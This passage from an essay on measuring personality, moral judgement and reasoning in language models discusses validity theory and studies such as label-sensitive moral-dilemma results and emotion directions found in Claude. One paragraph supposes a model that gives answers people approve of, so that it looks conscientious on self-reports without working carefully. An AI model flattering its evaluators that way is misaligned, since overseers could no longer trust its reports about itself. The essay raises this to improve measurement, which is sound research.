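where *m* is the model's own level, which stays the same under every persona, and *a*ₚ is the effect of the persona. Adding the same number to every score changes neither variances nor correlations, so *m* has no influence on alpha or on any of the validity figures. Suppose one model scores a full point higher on neuroticism than another under every persona. Their figures would be identical, although this point is exactly what someone would mean by calling the first model more neurotic. Real answers are messier, since the scale has ends and some models react more strongly to personas than others. But the statistics still describe how the model responds to the personas.

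Good role-play would produce the same pattern. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, researchers gave models the Big Five answers of 816 people and told them to answer nine other questionnaires as those people would. The correlations between the scales closely matched the human ones (R² above .88). Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* that models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus predicted such correlations better than most laypeople and academic experts. A model that can infer that a worried person probably also reports negative emotions can pass a criterion check for any persona. By Bayes' rule, a result that is about as likely under role-play as under a real trait does little to show which one produced it.

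The posts don't settle the question either, because the same description shaped both the posts and the questionnaire answers. The instructions required each post to "reflect the person's character and description". Across the four models, the prompted level correlated on average about .94 with the questionnaire score and about .77 with the estimate from the posts. If the score and the estimate were related only through the prompted level, they should correlate at roughly the product of those figures, .73. The observed correlation was .67. The comparison is rough, since the .67 covers all 2,250 descriptions and the other two figures cover only the 450 that targeted each trait. But the prompt could explain most or all of the agreement.

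If a score rises from 1 to almost 5 when a sentence in the prompt changes, this shows that the model follows instructions about personality well, but not that it has a trait of its own. Similarly, if a director told an actor to fill in a personality questionnaire first as a nervous recluse and then as a cheerful host, a psychologist could confirm that he played both parts consistently, but would not learn how nervous the actor himself is.

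Serapio-García and colleagues are fairly careful. They call the personality "synthetic", limit their main claim to certain models "under specific prompting configurations", and suspect that the abilities that let models follow instructions also help them emulate traits. A questionnaire that shows whether a prompt worked is useful to a developer who wants a chatbot to keep a cheerful persona. Others have used the result more broadly. *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models (2025)* cites it as support for the general claim that psychological assessments are reliable and valid for large language models, and concludes that these models likely have distinct personality traits, which is a claim about *m*.

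Hagendorff and colleagues also doubt self-reports, even though they support the wider programme. They regard a questionnaire result as a property of "a specific system prompt on a model", and prefer experiments that predict different behaviour from models with and without a given construct. For personality, such an experiment would have to distinguish a trait from a role the model plays well. It could drop the personas, compare many models in their default state, and check whether the ones that describe themselves as anxious also give more anxious advice. Early evidence on such predictions is discouraging. Contreras (2026) studied 25 models in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior* and found that their self-reports were stable but did not predict their behaviour.

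## The view that human tests must be rebuilt for language models

A researcher who gives a questionnaire to a language model has to choose the system prompt, context, temperature and scoring method, whereas a psychologist who gives one to a person makes few such choices. Some researchers think these choices change the test so much that it should be rebuilt for models before anyone interprets their scores.

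In Meehl's schema, each testing decision adds an auxiliary assumption. Standard checks don't remove these assumptions, because even a high Cronbach's alpha comes from one particular set of choices. The case for rebuilding the tests is strongest when one writes out the assumptions and compares the evidence for each in people with the evidence in models.

### Who the respondent is

When a person fills in a questionnaire, we know who the respondent is. That person has one body and one memory, and will probably get similar scores two months later. Lin cites correlations of .76 to .84 between scores eight weeks apart on a current Big Five inventory.

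A language model's test score could describe at least four things: the trained weights, the weights with a system prompt, a persona, or a single conversation. Their scores can differ widely. Changing the personality in the prompt moved GPT-4o's extraversion score across almost the whole scale, so a claim about "GPT-4o's extraversion" has to specify a prompt. Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024), in *Is Machine Psychology here?*, found that researchers had treated single models both as individuals and as populations, and neither fits well. In one experiment they cite, a model's answers to some items varied like those of a human population, but on other items it gave the same answer every time, as one person might.

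This choice also affects how much evidence a study contains. Lin gives the example of a researcher who collects 1,000 answers to one prompt from one model and analyses them as 1,000 participants. The answers can show precisely how that model responds to that prompt. But because they all come from one model, the confidence interval will be far too narrow for a claim about models in general.

### The conditions of the test

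People remember what they ticked earlier, and the norms for human questionnaires come from people who answered many items in one sitting. With a model, the researcher can ask all the items in one conversation, where earlier answers become part of the text the model continues, or start a fresh conversation for each item. Lin points out that if a superficial feature of the prompt produced the first answer, later answers in the same conversation may agree with it just to keep the conversation coherent. A high alpha from one long conversation is therefore weaker evidence of a trait than the same alpha from fresh ones. In long sessions, models can also contradict their earlier answers. Fresh conversations avoid both problems, but they depart from the conditions under which people took the test.

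People usually answer each item once, which is reasonable if their scores change little over several weeks. A model's answers are just as stable at temperature zero, but Löhn and colleagues note that this setting covers only a small part of what the model does. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, suggests repeating the whole questionnaire in 5 to 100 independent sessions, or until the 95% confidence interval for the mean is narrow enough, for example ±0.2 on a five-point scale. If the score varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.5, this takes about 24 sessions, since (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.2)² ≈ 24. More sessions reduce only random error, so if the wording of the instruction raises every answer, the estimate will be precise but too high.

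Researchers also assume that a respondent will be the same next month. Adults' personalities change slowly, but a company can update a model without telling its users. Lin writes that evidence of reliability expires with each new version. In one study he cites, though, GPT-3.5 Turbo's Big Five scores stayed stable over about four months and two versions. He also warns that GPT-4 may respond differently to identical prompts in March and in September. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of a model with openly available weights.

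### Changing the labels on a moral dilemma

People react to the wording of questions too, but they are unlikely to change their moral views just because a form labels its options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) tested whether such changes in labels affect models' moral judgements.

They started from an earlier study by Kazuhiro Takemoto, who had given models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment on what people want self-driving cars to do when the brakes fail. For example, a model might have to choose between killing three elderly pedestrians crossing on a red light and killing the three people in the car. A researcher can calculate from many such choices whom the model prefers to spare. Takemoto reported that most models, like people, preferred to save humans over pets and larger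 groups over smaller ones.

Oh and Demberg repeated the procedure on 50,000 scenarios with Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small model from Meta, and got nearly the same results as Takemoto had for that model, including a preference for sparing the elderly. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of the model's preferences reversed.

Part of the explanation is that Takemoto's software had not distributed the characters evenly between the two options in its scenarios. When the groups differed in age, the first option favoured the elderly in 6,385 scenarios and the young in 2,071. A model that always chose the first option would therefore seem to prefer the elderly about three quarters of the time. Llama 2 chose "Case 1" somewhat more often than "Case 2". With the new labels, it almost always either failed to give a valid answer or chose "(B)", the second option, which favoured the young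 just as often as the first favoured the elderly. An apparent preference for one group of people could therefore come from a preference for one label.

Oh and Demberg then balanced the scenarios and tested four open models with 16 versions of the prompt. The versions swapped the labels or the order of the scenarios, changed the symbols between parts of the prompt, or turned "Respond with one word only" into a question. None of this changed what the options meant. A model that guessed would change its answer about half the time.

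| Model | Answers that changed when the labels became (A) and (B) | Average change over seven variations that kept "Case 1" and "Case 2" | Scenarios with the same answer in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 53% | 48% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 38% | 20% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 36% | 34% | 1.28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 20% | 16% | 12.61% |

In the control scenarios, one option killed people and the other spared them. The models chose correctly much more reliably in these scenarios, so an inability to follow the instructions does not explain the results.

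Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about the moral judgements of language models cannot be upheld, which seems right for the small models. They also conclude that the models are not capable of moral reasoning in dilemmas, but the results for the largest model don't fully support this. A model that chose at random would give the same answer in all 16 versions in only about 0.003% of scenarios (2 × 0.5¹⁶). Llama 3.1 70B did so in 12.61% of them, and it was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets. The content of the scenarios must have influenced at least some of its choices. The study also didn't give the same 16 versions to people, and the models it tested all date from 2024 or earlier.

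In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Dolan (2025) reports that models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama tend to answer "no" more often than "yes" in moral dilemmas, so their advice may depend on which way round someone words the question.

### Turning text into an answer

A tick on a paper form needs little interpretation, and a psychologist can see which items a person left blank. Oh and Demberg used a search pattern to find the chosen option in the model's text, and excluded replies that did not clearly choose one. This removed about 20% of the 50,000 replies in their replication. In typical invalid replies, the model wrote that it could not choose, sometimes adding that people would die in both cases. Oh and Demberg consider this a good response in principle, but it did not count towards the model's calculated preferences. A psychologist would probably want to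 know why a person refused to answer one dilemma in five.

Constrained generation, which Meyer and colleagues used for open models, prevents invalid answers by making refusal impossible. This simplifies scoring, but it assumes that the model's most probable valid answer means the same as an answer it would have given freely. That assumption needs checking because the method of asking can change the result. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) found 67.6% agreement between answering protocols, and only 35.7% of cases matched across all three.

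### What the items take for granted

The test item "Get stressed out easily" presupposes that the respondent has been in stressful situations and remembers how she reacted, and usually that her body reacted too. Psychologists can safely assume this about people. Löhn and colleagues note that models have no body to show the physiological side of a construct and respond only to their input. A model will usually still produce a rating, but the rating could reflect how people write about stress.

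Some tests need larger changes. Researchers study theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want, by showing children a scene with dolls and objects and asking about it. To test language models, they turn the scene into a written story. The written version is a different test and needs its own evidence of validity.

### Seven requirements and 25 studies

Löhn and colleagues checked whether 25 studies of language models met seven requirements from two sets of professional standards for testing people. The studies date from June 2022 to September 2023 and used 34 tests of 12 constructs.

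| Requirement | What it asks for | What the studies did |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Stable scores over repeated runs and equivalent wordings | Several gave some evidence, but only one found support for reliability by changing the order of the answer options |
| Validity | Evidence that the test measures the construct | Most gave none |
| Suitability | A format the model can read and answer | They addressed this most often, but did not validate tests that they had converted into text |
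| Non-disclosure | No test material in the training data | Nine changed the items, and one of these showed that the new items worked like the originals |
| Validity for all models | Evidence for each model in a comparison | One of the ten relevant studies gave it |
| Validity of translations | Evidence for each language version | Two used more than one language, and one of these had validated translations |
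| Transparent use | A procedure others can repeat | Two fully met it, mostly because the others used commercial models that might disappear |

None of the studies met every requirement, even though Löhn and colleagues gave the top mark on a requirement for any evidence that a study had met it. They concluded that psychologists need constructs defined for language models, and they advised against comparing the scores of people and models for now.

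Some practices have improved since late 2023. Meyer and colleagues mostly used models with openly available weights, so others can repeat their tests on the same systems, and Li and colleagues checked validity separately for each model. Lin's workflow lists what researchers should report, including the exact model version, the date and the raw outputs. But Lin still finds in his review that many studies make claims about models' personality or moral reasoning without first establishing that their tests can measure these things.

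### Computational analogs

Lin thinks researchers should define "computational analogs" of human constructs, which keep a construct's role in a theory without assuming the same mechanism as in people. In his example, the analog of anxiety might be a pattern of frequent expressions of uncertainty, negative language and hesitation in responses, without the bodily reaction to threat. The analog of conscientiousness could appear as well-organised answers and careful attention to instructions, without self-discipline.

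To test such a construct, Lin recommends removing references to bodies, feelings and personal history, and replacing self-descriptions with scenarios that produce observable behaviour. Researchers should also reword published items, which a model may have seen in training. For anxiety, "Get stressed out easily" could become requests for advice, such as whether yoghurt is safe to eat a day after its date, and researchers would count the warnings in the replies. Lin also advises against prompts that reveal too much about the desired behaviour. For example, asking the model to describe how a highly conscientious person would organise their week mostly tests whether it can follow instructions.

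He also has rules for naming the result. By default, the name should describe the behaviour, such as "response-organization tendency". To call it "conscientiousness-analogous", researchers have to argue that part of the human theory applies to it. They should use the human term itself only if they can show measurement equivalence, which requires, roughly, that a person and a model with the same level of the attribute are equally likely to choose each rating. Otherwise a 4 from a person and a 4 from a model could stand for different levels.

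The anxiety example shows how difficult this could be. A model with nothing in it that plays the role of anxiety might still give many warnings because its developers trained it to. To tell the difference, researchers would have to test other predictions of the theory, such as whether a threatening situation increases the warnings and also changes the model's decisions elsewhere. Coda-Forno and others did something similar in 2023 by using prompts to induce anxiety in models and studying the effect on cognitive tasks. Löhn and colleagues object that nobody had validated the comparison measure for language models either.

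### The category-error objection

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and some of their colleagues in cognitive science make the more radical claim that treating these systems as minds is a category error. The term comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who imagined a visitor who sees a university's colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is, wrongly thinking it is another building. Van Rooij and Guest argue that a psychologist who studies an AI system as if it were a human mind makes the same kind of mistake.

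Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, describes AI as a relationship between people and technology in which artifacts appear to do human cognitive work. She compares an abacus with mental arithmetic, and an alarm clock with a knocker-upper, a person paid to wake people for work. An abacus helps people add, but nobody would give it a numeracy test. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's questionnaire answers tell us about a tool that people made from human writing, and they can't reveal a respondent's neuroticism because there is no respondent.

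In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2023) consider it useful to understand human cognition as a form of computation, but they object to treating an artifact as if it were a mind or a theory of one. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest connect this objection to psychology's weak theories and its preference for running tasks and testing for effects. They worry that combining this approach with AI research will make both problems worse, and would prefer the two fields to work together on the scope and limits of computational models of human cognition.

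This is a good objection to concluding from a neuroticism score that a model has a neurotic mind, but it is weaker against claims about behaviour. One chatbot can give more warnings about yoghurt than another whether or not either has a mind, just as glass can be brittle without having one. Ryle himself thought that many mental words describe dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways under certain conditions. Someone who accepts his point about category errors could still study a chatbot's dispositions.

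### How much of the human theory to keep

Rebuilding the constructs themselves also creates a problem. If researchers defined "anxiety" in models purely by what they found in models, the word would no longer mean what readers take it to mean. It keeps its ordinary meaning only if the human theory still determines what counts as anxiety. In that theory, for example, anxiety increases under threat and makes people avoid risks. Researchers can replace the items, format and scoring, but if they also replace the theory, they have a new construct and should give it a new name.

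Lin's requirement that an analog keep its theoretical role partly deals with this, but it also means that weaknesses in the human theory carry over. Until psychologists choose between the common-cause and network theories of anxiety, it isn't clear which one the analog in a model should resemble.

Even when human tests fail, models may still have dispositions. Lin suggests that the method may be at fault, and cites two studies with better results. In one, researchers inferred models' values from free text instead of ratings, and largely reproduced the structure that psychologists had proposed for human values. In the other, researchers added detailed scenarios to a personality test and found sensible relations between traits, such as a strong negative correlation between agreeableness and the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

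Rebuilding a test does not guarantee that it will work, though. Contreras's instrument was designed for language models, but its scores still didn't predict what the models did. It may have measured the wrong dispositions, or the models may not have had stable ones, and we can't tell which from the failed prediction alone.

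## The view that validity is a well-supported interpretation of scores

Psychologists have long faced failed predictions like Contreras's. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) offered three explanations for test scores that don't predict what they should: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the study tested the prediction badly. Choosing between them takes evidence from outside the study. Cronbach and Meehl also thought it was, in one sense, naive to ask whether a test is valid, writing that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

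The same questionnaire can support the claim that a woman worries more than most people but not the claim that a language model is neurotic. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane later built broader accounts of validity on this idea.

### A construct's place in a network

Some tests have an obvious criterion. An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks only needs to know whether the scores predict good work. An anxiety test has no such criterion, because even a psychiatrist's rating is a fallible measure. Cronbach and Meehl therefore defined a construct by the system of laws in which it occurs, which they called a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. The laws can connect constructs with each other, constructs with observable behaviour, or one kind of behaviour with another. At least some of them must involve observations, or nobody could test the network.

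For example, suppose scores on a new test correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. If the researcher says the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can object that it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that the test also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .55 with how much electric shocks disrupt people's thinking, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Anxiety explains this pattern much better than ambition does.

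A statistic's value as evidence also depends on the network. High agreement between items (internal consistency) supports a scale only if the theory of the trait predicts it, and Cronbach and Meehl warned that it can even lower validity.

They compared this with physics. Physicists speak of the temperature of both the sun and the gas in a room, although they measure the two in completely different ways, because a well-supported theory connects the measurements. By the same standard, researchers could use "anxiety" for both a person and a model if such a theory connected the two measurements, but not just because both were given the same items.

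### From one judgement to a chain of inferences

Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, objected to treating different types of validity as substitutes for each other. In 1989 he set out a unified account, which he summarised in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). In this account, every kind of evidence contributes to one "overall evaluative judgment" about whether it is appropriate to interpret and use the scores in a certain way. Scores depend on the respondents and the setting as well as the items, so researchers have to check whether the scores mean the same thing in a new group.

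Messick describes two main threats to the meaning of test scores. A test can leave out part of the construct, or something other than the construct can influence the scores. A reading test, for example, is too easy for someone who already knows the passage. Messick also counts the social consequences of testing as evidence about validity, especially when harm results from one of these two threats.

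Kane divides the judgement into steps. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, asks researchers to write out the claims that lead from the answers to the intended use, and then to evaluate them. He discusses four types of inference, which a driving test can illustrate:

- Scoring: the examiner's marks reflect how the learner drove.
- Generalisation: the learner would get similar marks on another route with another examiner.
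- Extrapolation: driving in the test resembles driving on an ordinary day.
- Decision: people with these marks should get a licence.

Each step needs its own evidence. According to *Validation of educational assessments*, examiner training can support scoring, reliability can support generalisation, and a realistic setting can support extrapolation.

Messick and Kane differ somewhat on missing evidence. Messick allowed researchers who couldn't collect one kind of evidence to rely more on other kinds. This is harder in Kane's chain of inferences, because even perfect scoring of a driving test would not help if people drove carefully only during the test.

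### Five kinds of evidence

The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three American professional associations, treats validity as an argument for a particular interpretation of scores. It distinguishes five kinds of evidence, and Lin applies each to language models.

| Kind of evidence | Question | Example of a problem with models |
|---|---|---|
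| Content | Do the items cover the construct? | Researchers use one moral dilemma to measure all moral reasoning |
| Response processes | Do respondents reach their answers in the way the interpretation assumes? | A model repeats associations from training text |
| Internal structure | Do the items group together as the theory predicts? | Factor models based on human answers fit the model's answers badly |
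| Relations to other variables | Do scores relate to other measures and to behaviour as the theory predicts? | A model scores low on extraversion but writes highly extraverted text |
| Consequences | What happens when people interpret and use the scores in this way? | Researchers mistake a stereotype in the training text for the model's own attitude |

Lin gives a good example of why the response process matters. In one study, Llama 2 70B did poorly on most theory-of-mind tests but outscored both GPT-4 and people at recognising faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Llama tended to answer that the character didn't know the relevant fact, even in stories the researchers added to imply that the character did. GPT-4 gave no definite answer when asked whether a character knew, but answered correctly when asked whether it was more likely that the character knew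 or didn't. A researcher with only the original scores would have ranked the two models wrongly.

### More ambitious claims need more evidence

Lin calls his framework "dual-validity" because it combines this account of what scores mean with a second tradition, which concerns when an experiment shows cause and effect. Studies of models often need both, because the same output serves as a measurement and as the result of an experiment.

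In one study he describes, researchers told a model that a product cost $8 instead of $5. The model responded as though competitors' prices and past prices had changed too, and at first its probability of buying rose with the price. The researchers could measure this probability well enough, but they had changed more than the price. When they explained the experimental change to the model, they got a plausible demand curve.

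The amount of evidence Lin asks for depends on the claim. Suppose a researcher uses a model to label how anxious diary entries sound. She needs to show that the labels agree with a trusted standard and stay the same when the prompt changes slightly, but she doesn't need to show anything about anxiety in the model.

If she claims instead that the model itself shows a pattern resembling anxiety, she is making what Lin calls a behavioural characterisation. She then needs reliable scores, evidence that they reflect such a pattern, and controls for the testing conditions.

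When researchers use a model to simulate people, for example to answer as nurses would, Lin also requires its answers to match human data from that population. The match should hold when the format changes. The most ambitious use is cognitive modelling, where a researcher might claim that the model shows how anxiety works in people. Such a claim needs evidence about the model's internal processes or representations, because similar answers can come from different mechanisms.

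Lin leaves open whether researchers must always meet these requirements in order. Psychologists might learn something from a simple model of one memory mechanism even if it doesn't imitate any group's answers. The order is more convincing for personality claims. A claim about a model's personality is already a behavioural characterisation, so the accuracy checks that suffice for a labelling tool don't support it.

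### "Model X is conscientious"

Kane's method shows how much a claim like "model X is conscientious" assumes. Suppose a researcher gives X the 24 conscientiousness items from Johnson's questionnaire in fresh chats, gets an average score of 4.6 out of 5, and concludes that X is conscientious. A company then chooses X to keep its accounts.

| Step | What it assumes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From text to rating | The recorded number matches the answer X would give freely | Partial: software can record valid ratings, but in moral dilemmas the answering method changed many answers |
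| From one score to a stable score | Other wordings, scale orders and sessions would give similar results | Mixed: GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores held steady for months, but other studies got different profiles after reversing the scale |
| From a stable score to the construct | A habit of agreeing, for example, does not explain the ratings | Weak: models have agreed both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts |
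| From the score to related constructs | The score relates to other attributes as it does in people | Some, for personas: in Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated .74 with valuing achievement |
| From self-description to work | X works carefully and finishes what it starts | Mostly negative: the self-reports of Contreras's 25 models did not predict their behaviour |
| From work to use | Choosing models by this score leads to better accounts | None in Lin's review |

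None of this shows that X is careless. The evidence is strongest for the early steps, but the company mainly cares about the last two steps. The company could skip the questionnaire and test X's work directly by counting mistakes in a set of trial accounts.

The researcher could also make a smaller claim, such as that X's answers to a particular prompt describe it as organised and thorough. That claim depends only on the first two steps, and she could check both in an afternoon.

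Test scores can predict a model's behaviour. Lin cites a test that researchers adapted from the Implicit Association Test, which measures associations between ideas without asking people to describe themselves. The adapted test used 5,000 neutral words to measure whether a model leaned towards positive or negative associations, and its scores correlated above .85 with the sentiment of text the model wrote. But a model's word associations are much more closely related to the tone of its writing than a conscientiousness questionnaire is to bookkeeping, and Cronbach and Meehl gave more weight to successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour.

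### Reasoning needs a network before a benchmark

AI researchers usually measure abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should specify a construct's network before building a benchmark for it. He thinks Kane's method helps people defend conclusions from scores but helps little in deciding what a word like "reasoning" means. Kane accepts that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network.

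Freiesleben, a philosopher in Munich, starts with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities based on correlations between tests. The lowest of its three levels consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a logical syllogism. The middle level consists of broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The top level is a general factor that accounts for the correlations between the broad abilities.

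This places reasoning in a network of constructs. Reasoning covers several kinds of task, and people who are good at it should also tend to have good working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Freiesleben adds that reasoning should be roughly independent of emotional intelligence. A benchmark with only number sequences therefore covers too little of reasoning. If a benchmark's scores rise with emotional intelligence, it probably also measures something other than reasoning.

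He would therefore have researchers build a separate benchmark for each task, then check that its items represent the task and that two independent benchmarks for it give similar results. One difficulty is that a model could answer some items from memory. A person who has never seen the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 has to work out that the next number is 21, but the Fibonacci sequence was almost certainly in the model's training data.

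Researchers would then combine the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning and test many models. If the correlations across models match the predictions, the benchmark measures reasoning "relative to" that network. Otherwise, researchers have to change the benchmark or the network. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is less mature than psychological testing.

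### Can a claim about validity fail?

Some critics think these accounts make validity so broad that no test can clearly fail. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "validity" covers two incompatible concerns, whether evidence supports an interpretation of the scores and whether it supports using them for some purpose. A questionnaire might measure conscientiousness well and still be a poor way to choose a model for writing comedy. If one verdict covers both concerns, a good result on one could hide a bad result on the other.

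Messick replies that validity comes in degrees. In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), he wrote that new findings can strengthen or contradict the existing case for an interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl were stricter. They thought that evidence that was mainly negative should act as a "stop sign" for using a published test, and that a researcher who kept getting negative results could no longer claim to measure the construct.

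They also showed how to put rough limits on validity. Suppose a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and the theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in the scores (.40²) does not reflect creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with solving unusual problems in a laboratory, a tentative lower limit for the share that reflects creativity is 36% (.60²). The true share would lie between 36% and 84%. A new study could narrow this wide range or contradict the assumptions behind it.

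A claim can fail if researchers state beforehand what would count against it. For instance, all four of Li and colleagues' models would have failed if they had been required to match people on whether usefulness or ease of use mattered more. Keeping Kane's decision step separate also answers much of Cizek's objection, because researchers can then accept an interpretation of the scores but reject a use of them.

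### Thin networks

Another objection is that psychologists know too few laws to fix the meaning of their constructs. Borsboom, whose own account requires an attribute that causes the scores, thinks the method can identify few if any psychological terms. Cronbach and Meehl largely conceded the point about the laws. They wrote that "we do not yet know precisely what anxiety is", but held that even an incomplete network of laws gives a construct whatever meaning it has. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow their advice to test measures against such networks, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

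Freiesleben replies that networks are thin because it is hard to give the same people dozens of tests. Researchers can easily run many more tasks on the same language models. This is an advantage, but more correlations don't always rule out more explanations.

Suppose a network links conscientiousness to describing oneself as reliable and to valuing achievement. A model that has learned to give answers people approve of could pass both checks without being careful in its work, and more questionnaires might not reveal this. Researchers need a test on which a careful model and an approval-seeking one would behave differently. They could see whether the model catches wrong figures in a long document when the prompt doesn't mention checking. One such test would do more to establish what the score means than many more correlations between self-ratings.

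### A human network for a model

Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as an attribute "of people", and the laws in a human network might not hold for a language model, as Freiesleben accepts. He still recommends starting from the human network because readers will understand "reasoning" as they do when talking about people, and will expect the related abilities to come with it.

He cites studies suggesting that models can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. In people, limited working memory makes it hard to keep track of a long argument. A model that writes out its steps can keep them in its context window, so the limit that connects the two abilities in people may matter less or work differently. If so, the mismatch in scores could come from an error in the network, not a problem with the benchmarks.

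This makes Freiesleben's advice to suspect the benchmark first somewhat risky. The advice protects the human theory from contrary evidence. By Meehl's standard, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory has a good claim to that protection for human abilities, but not yet for language models. Researchers could reduce the risk by deciding in advance how many independent, well-checked benchmarks would have to conflict with the network before they changed it.

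Cronbach and Meehl required anyone who changed a network to test the new version on fresh data, normally before publishing it. A researcher who decides that reasoning and working memory are separate in models should therefore predict how they will differ in models she hasn't tested. If she is right, she has the start of a theory of reasoning in models, but people who read that a model "reasons well" could no longer assume it has the related abilities they would expect in a person.

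## The view that a valid test needs a real attribute that causes the scores

Cronbach, Meehl, Messick and Kane allow a researcher to defend an interpretation of an anxiety score without first settling whether anxiety exists. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler and stricter account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is valid for temperature because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. An anxiety scale is valid if people really differ in anxiety and these differences lead them to give different answers.

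In *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, the doctoral dissertation behind the article, Borsboom (2017, online copy) separates validity from validation. Validity is a property that a test has or lacks, whatever anyone believes about it, and validation is the work of finding out whether a test has it. He thinks Messick and others were wrong to define validity as a judgement, because validity is what the judgement is about.

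Borsboom illustrates this with a joke test with one item: write down a number between 70 and 130. He interprets the answers as measuring no psychological attribute, and supports this by noting that they don't correlate with height, IQ or extraversion. This interpretation is very well supported, but the test is obviously invalid. Defenders of the older accounts could object that they only meant interpretations of the form "this test measures that attribute". Borsboom answers that such an interpretation is correct only if the test does measure the attribute, so the definition of validity might as well require this.

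### Why correlations are not enough

Most of the standard checks on language models use correlations. On the causal account, a correlation can be evidence that a test is valid, but even a perfect one doesn't make the test valid. The loudness of thunder rises and falls with the brightness of lightning because both depend on the strength of the discharge and how far away it is, but a microphone that records thunder doesn't measure light. Similarly, a bathroom scale doesn't measure height, even though height and weight correlate at about .80 in the general population, well above the .60 that Serapio-García and colleagues required of two tests of the same trait.

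If nearly everything correlates with everything else, as Meehl's crud factor suggests, a correlational definition of validity also makes nearly every test slightly valid for nearly every attribute. The causal definition avoids this because most things don't cause each other.

Correlations also depend on who or what takes the test. If someone uses a perfect ruler on rods of the same length, the readings can't correlate with the lengths, since neither varies. The ruler still measures length, because a longer rod would give a different reading. Similarly, if a model always rates "I worry about things" as 4, that is no evidence against the scale. Validity depends on whether the rating would change if the attribute did.

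Borsboom and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should study how the attribute affects the score instead of how it relates to other attributes. The woman who filled in Johnson's questionnaire presumably remembered times when she had worried, then compared herself with other people and chose a point on the scale. If psychologists could show that differences in anxiety cause differences in ratings through these steps, they would have a much better case for the scale than a high alpha gives them. In a language model, the steps end with a probability for each possible rating, and the researcher has to find out what influenced those probabilities.

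### What could the attribute be in a model?

The first condition is that the attribute exists, because otherwise there is nothing to measure. Lin applies the causal account to language models and notes that good psychometric statistics don't show what, if anything, a score measures in the model.

One candidate for the attribute is an internal representation, a pattern in the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. If such a pattern caused a model to give worried answers and anxious advice, a realist, someone who thinks the attribute must really exist, could point to that pattern as the attribute.

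Another candidate is a disposition over a stated range of contexts, such as a tendency to give many warnings in advice about food, travel and medicine. The range has to extend beyond the questionnaire. If "neurotic" only means that the model tends to agree with neuroticism items, calling it neurotic only restates the score and can't explain it.

Borsboom sees a problem with treating a disposition as the cause of one person's answers. He claims only that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their IQ scores, not that John's intelligence causes John's score. For language models, the matching claim would be that differences in cautiousness between models cause differences in their anxiety ratings. This claim is weaker, since nobody has to find cautiousness inside each network, but it does require models that differ in cautiousness.

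Finally, there may be no attribute. The score would then resemble socioeconomic status, which researchers build from variables such as income, education and neighbourhood. In Borsboom's view, they construct this index rather than measure it, so the choice of variables depends on convention and usefulness. A model's personality profile could likewise be a convenient summary of 120 answers. A developer might find it useful, but it wouldn't explain why the model gave those answers.

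### Emotion directions in Claude

The causal condition is easier to investigate if researchers can find a candidate attribute and change it. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, can sometimes do this. At each token, a network computes many numbers, called activations, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. Researchers can probe a model by measuring how far its activations point in that direction. They can also steer it by adding a multiple of that direction to its activations while it runs.

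In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, looked for such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion about a character who feels it. To find a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed patterns prominent in emotionally neutral text.

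The directions respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When the team varied only the dose in "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", the readings changed as the dose became dangerous.

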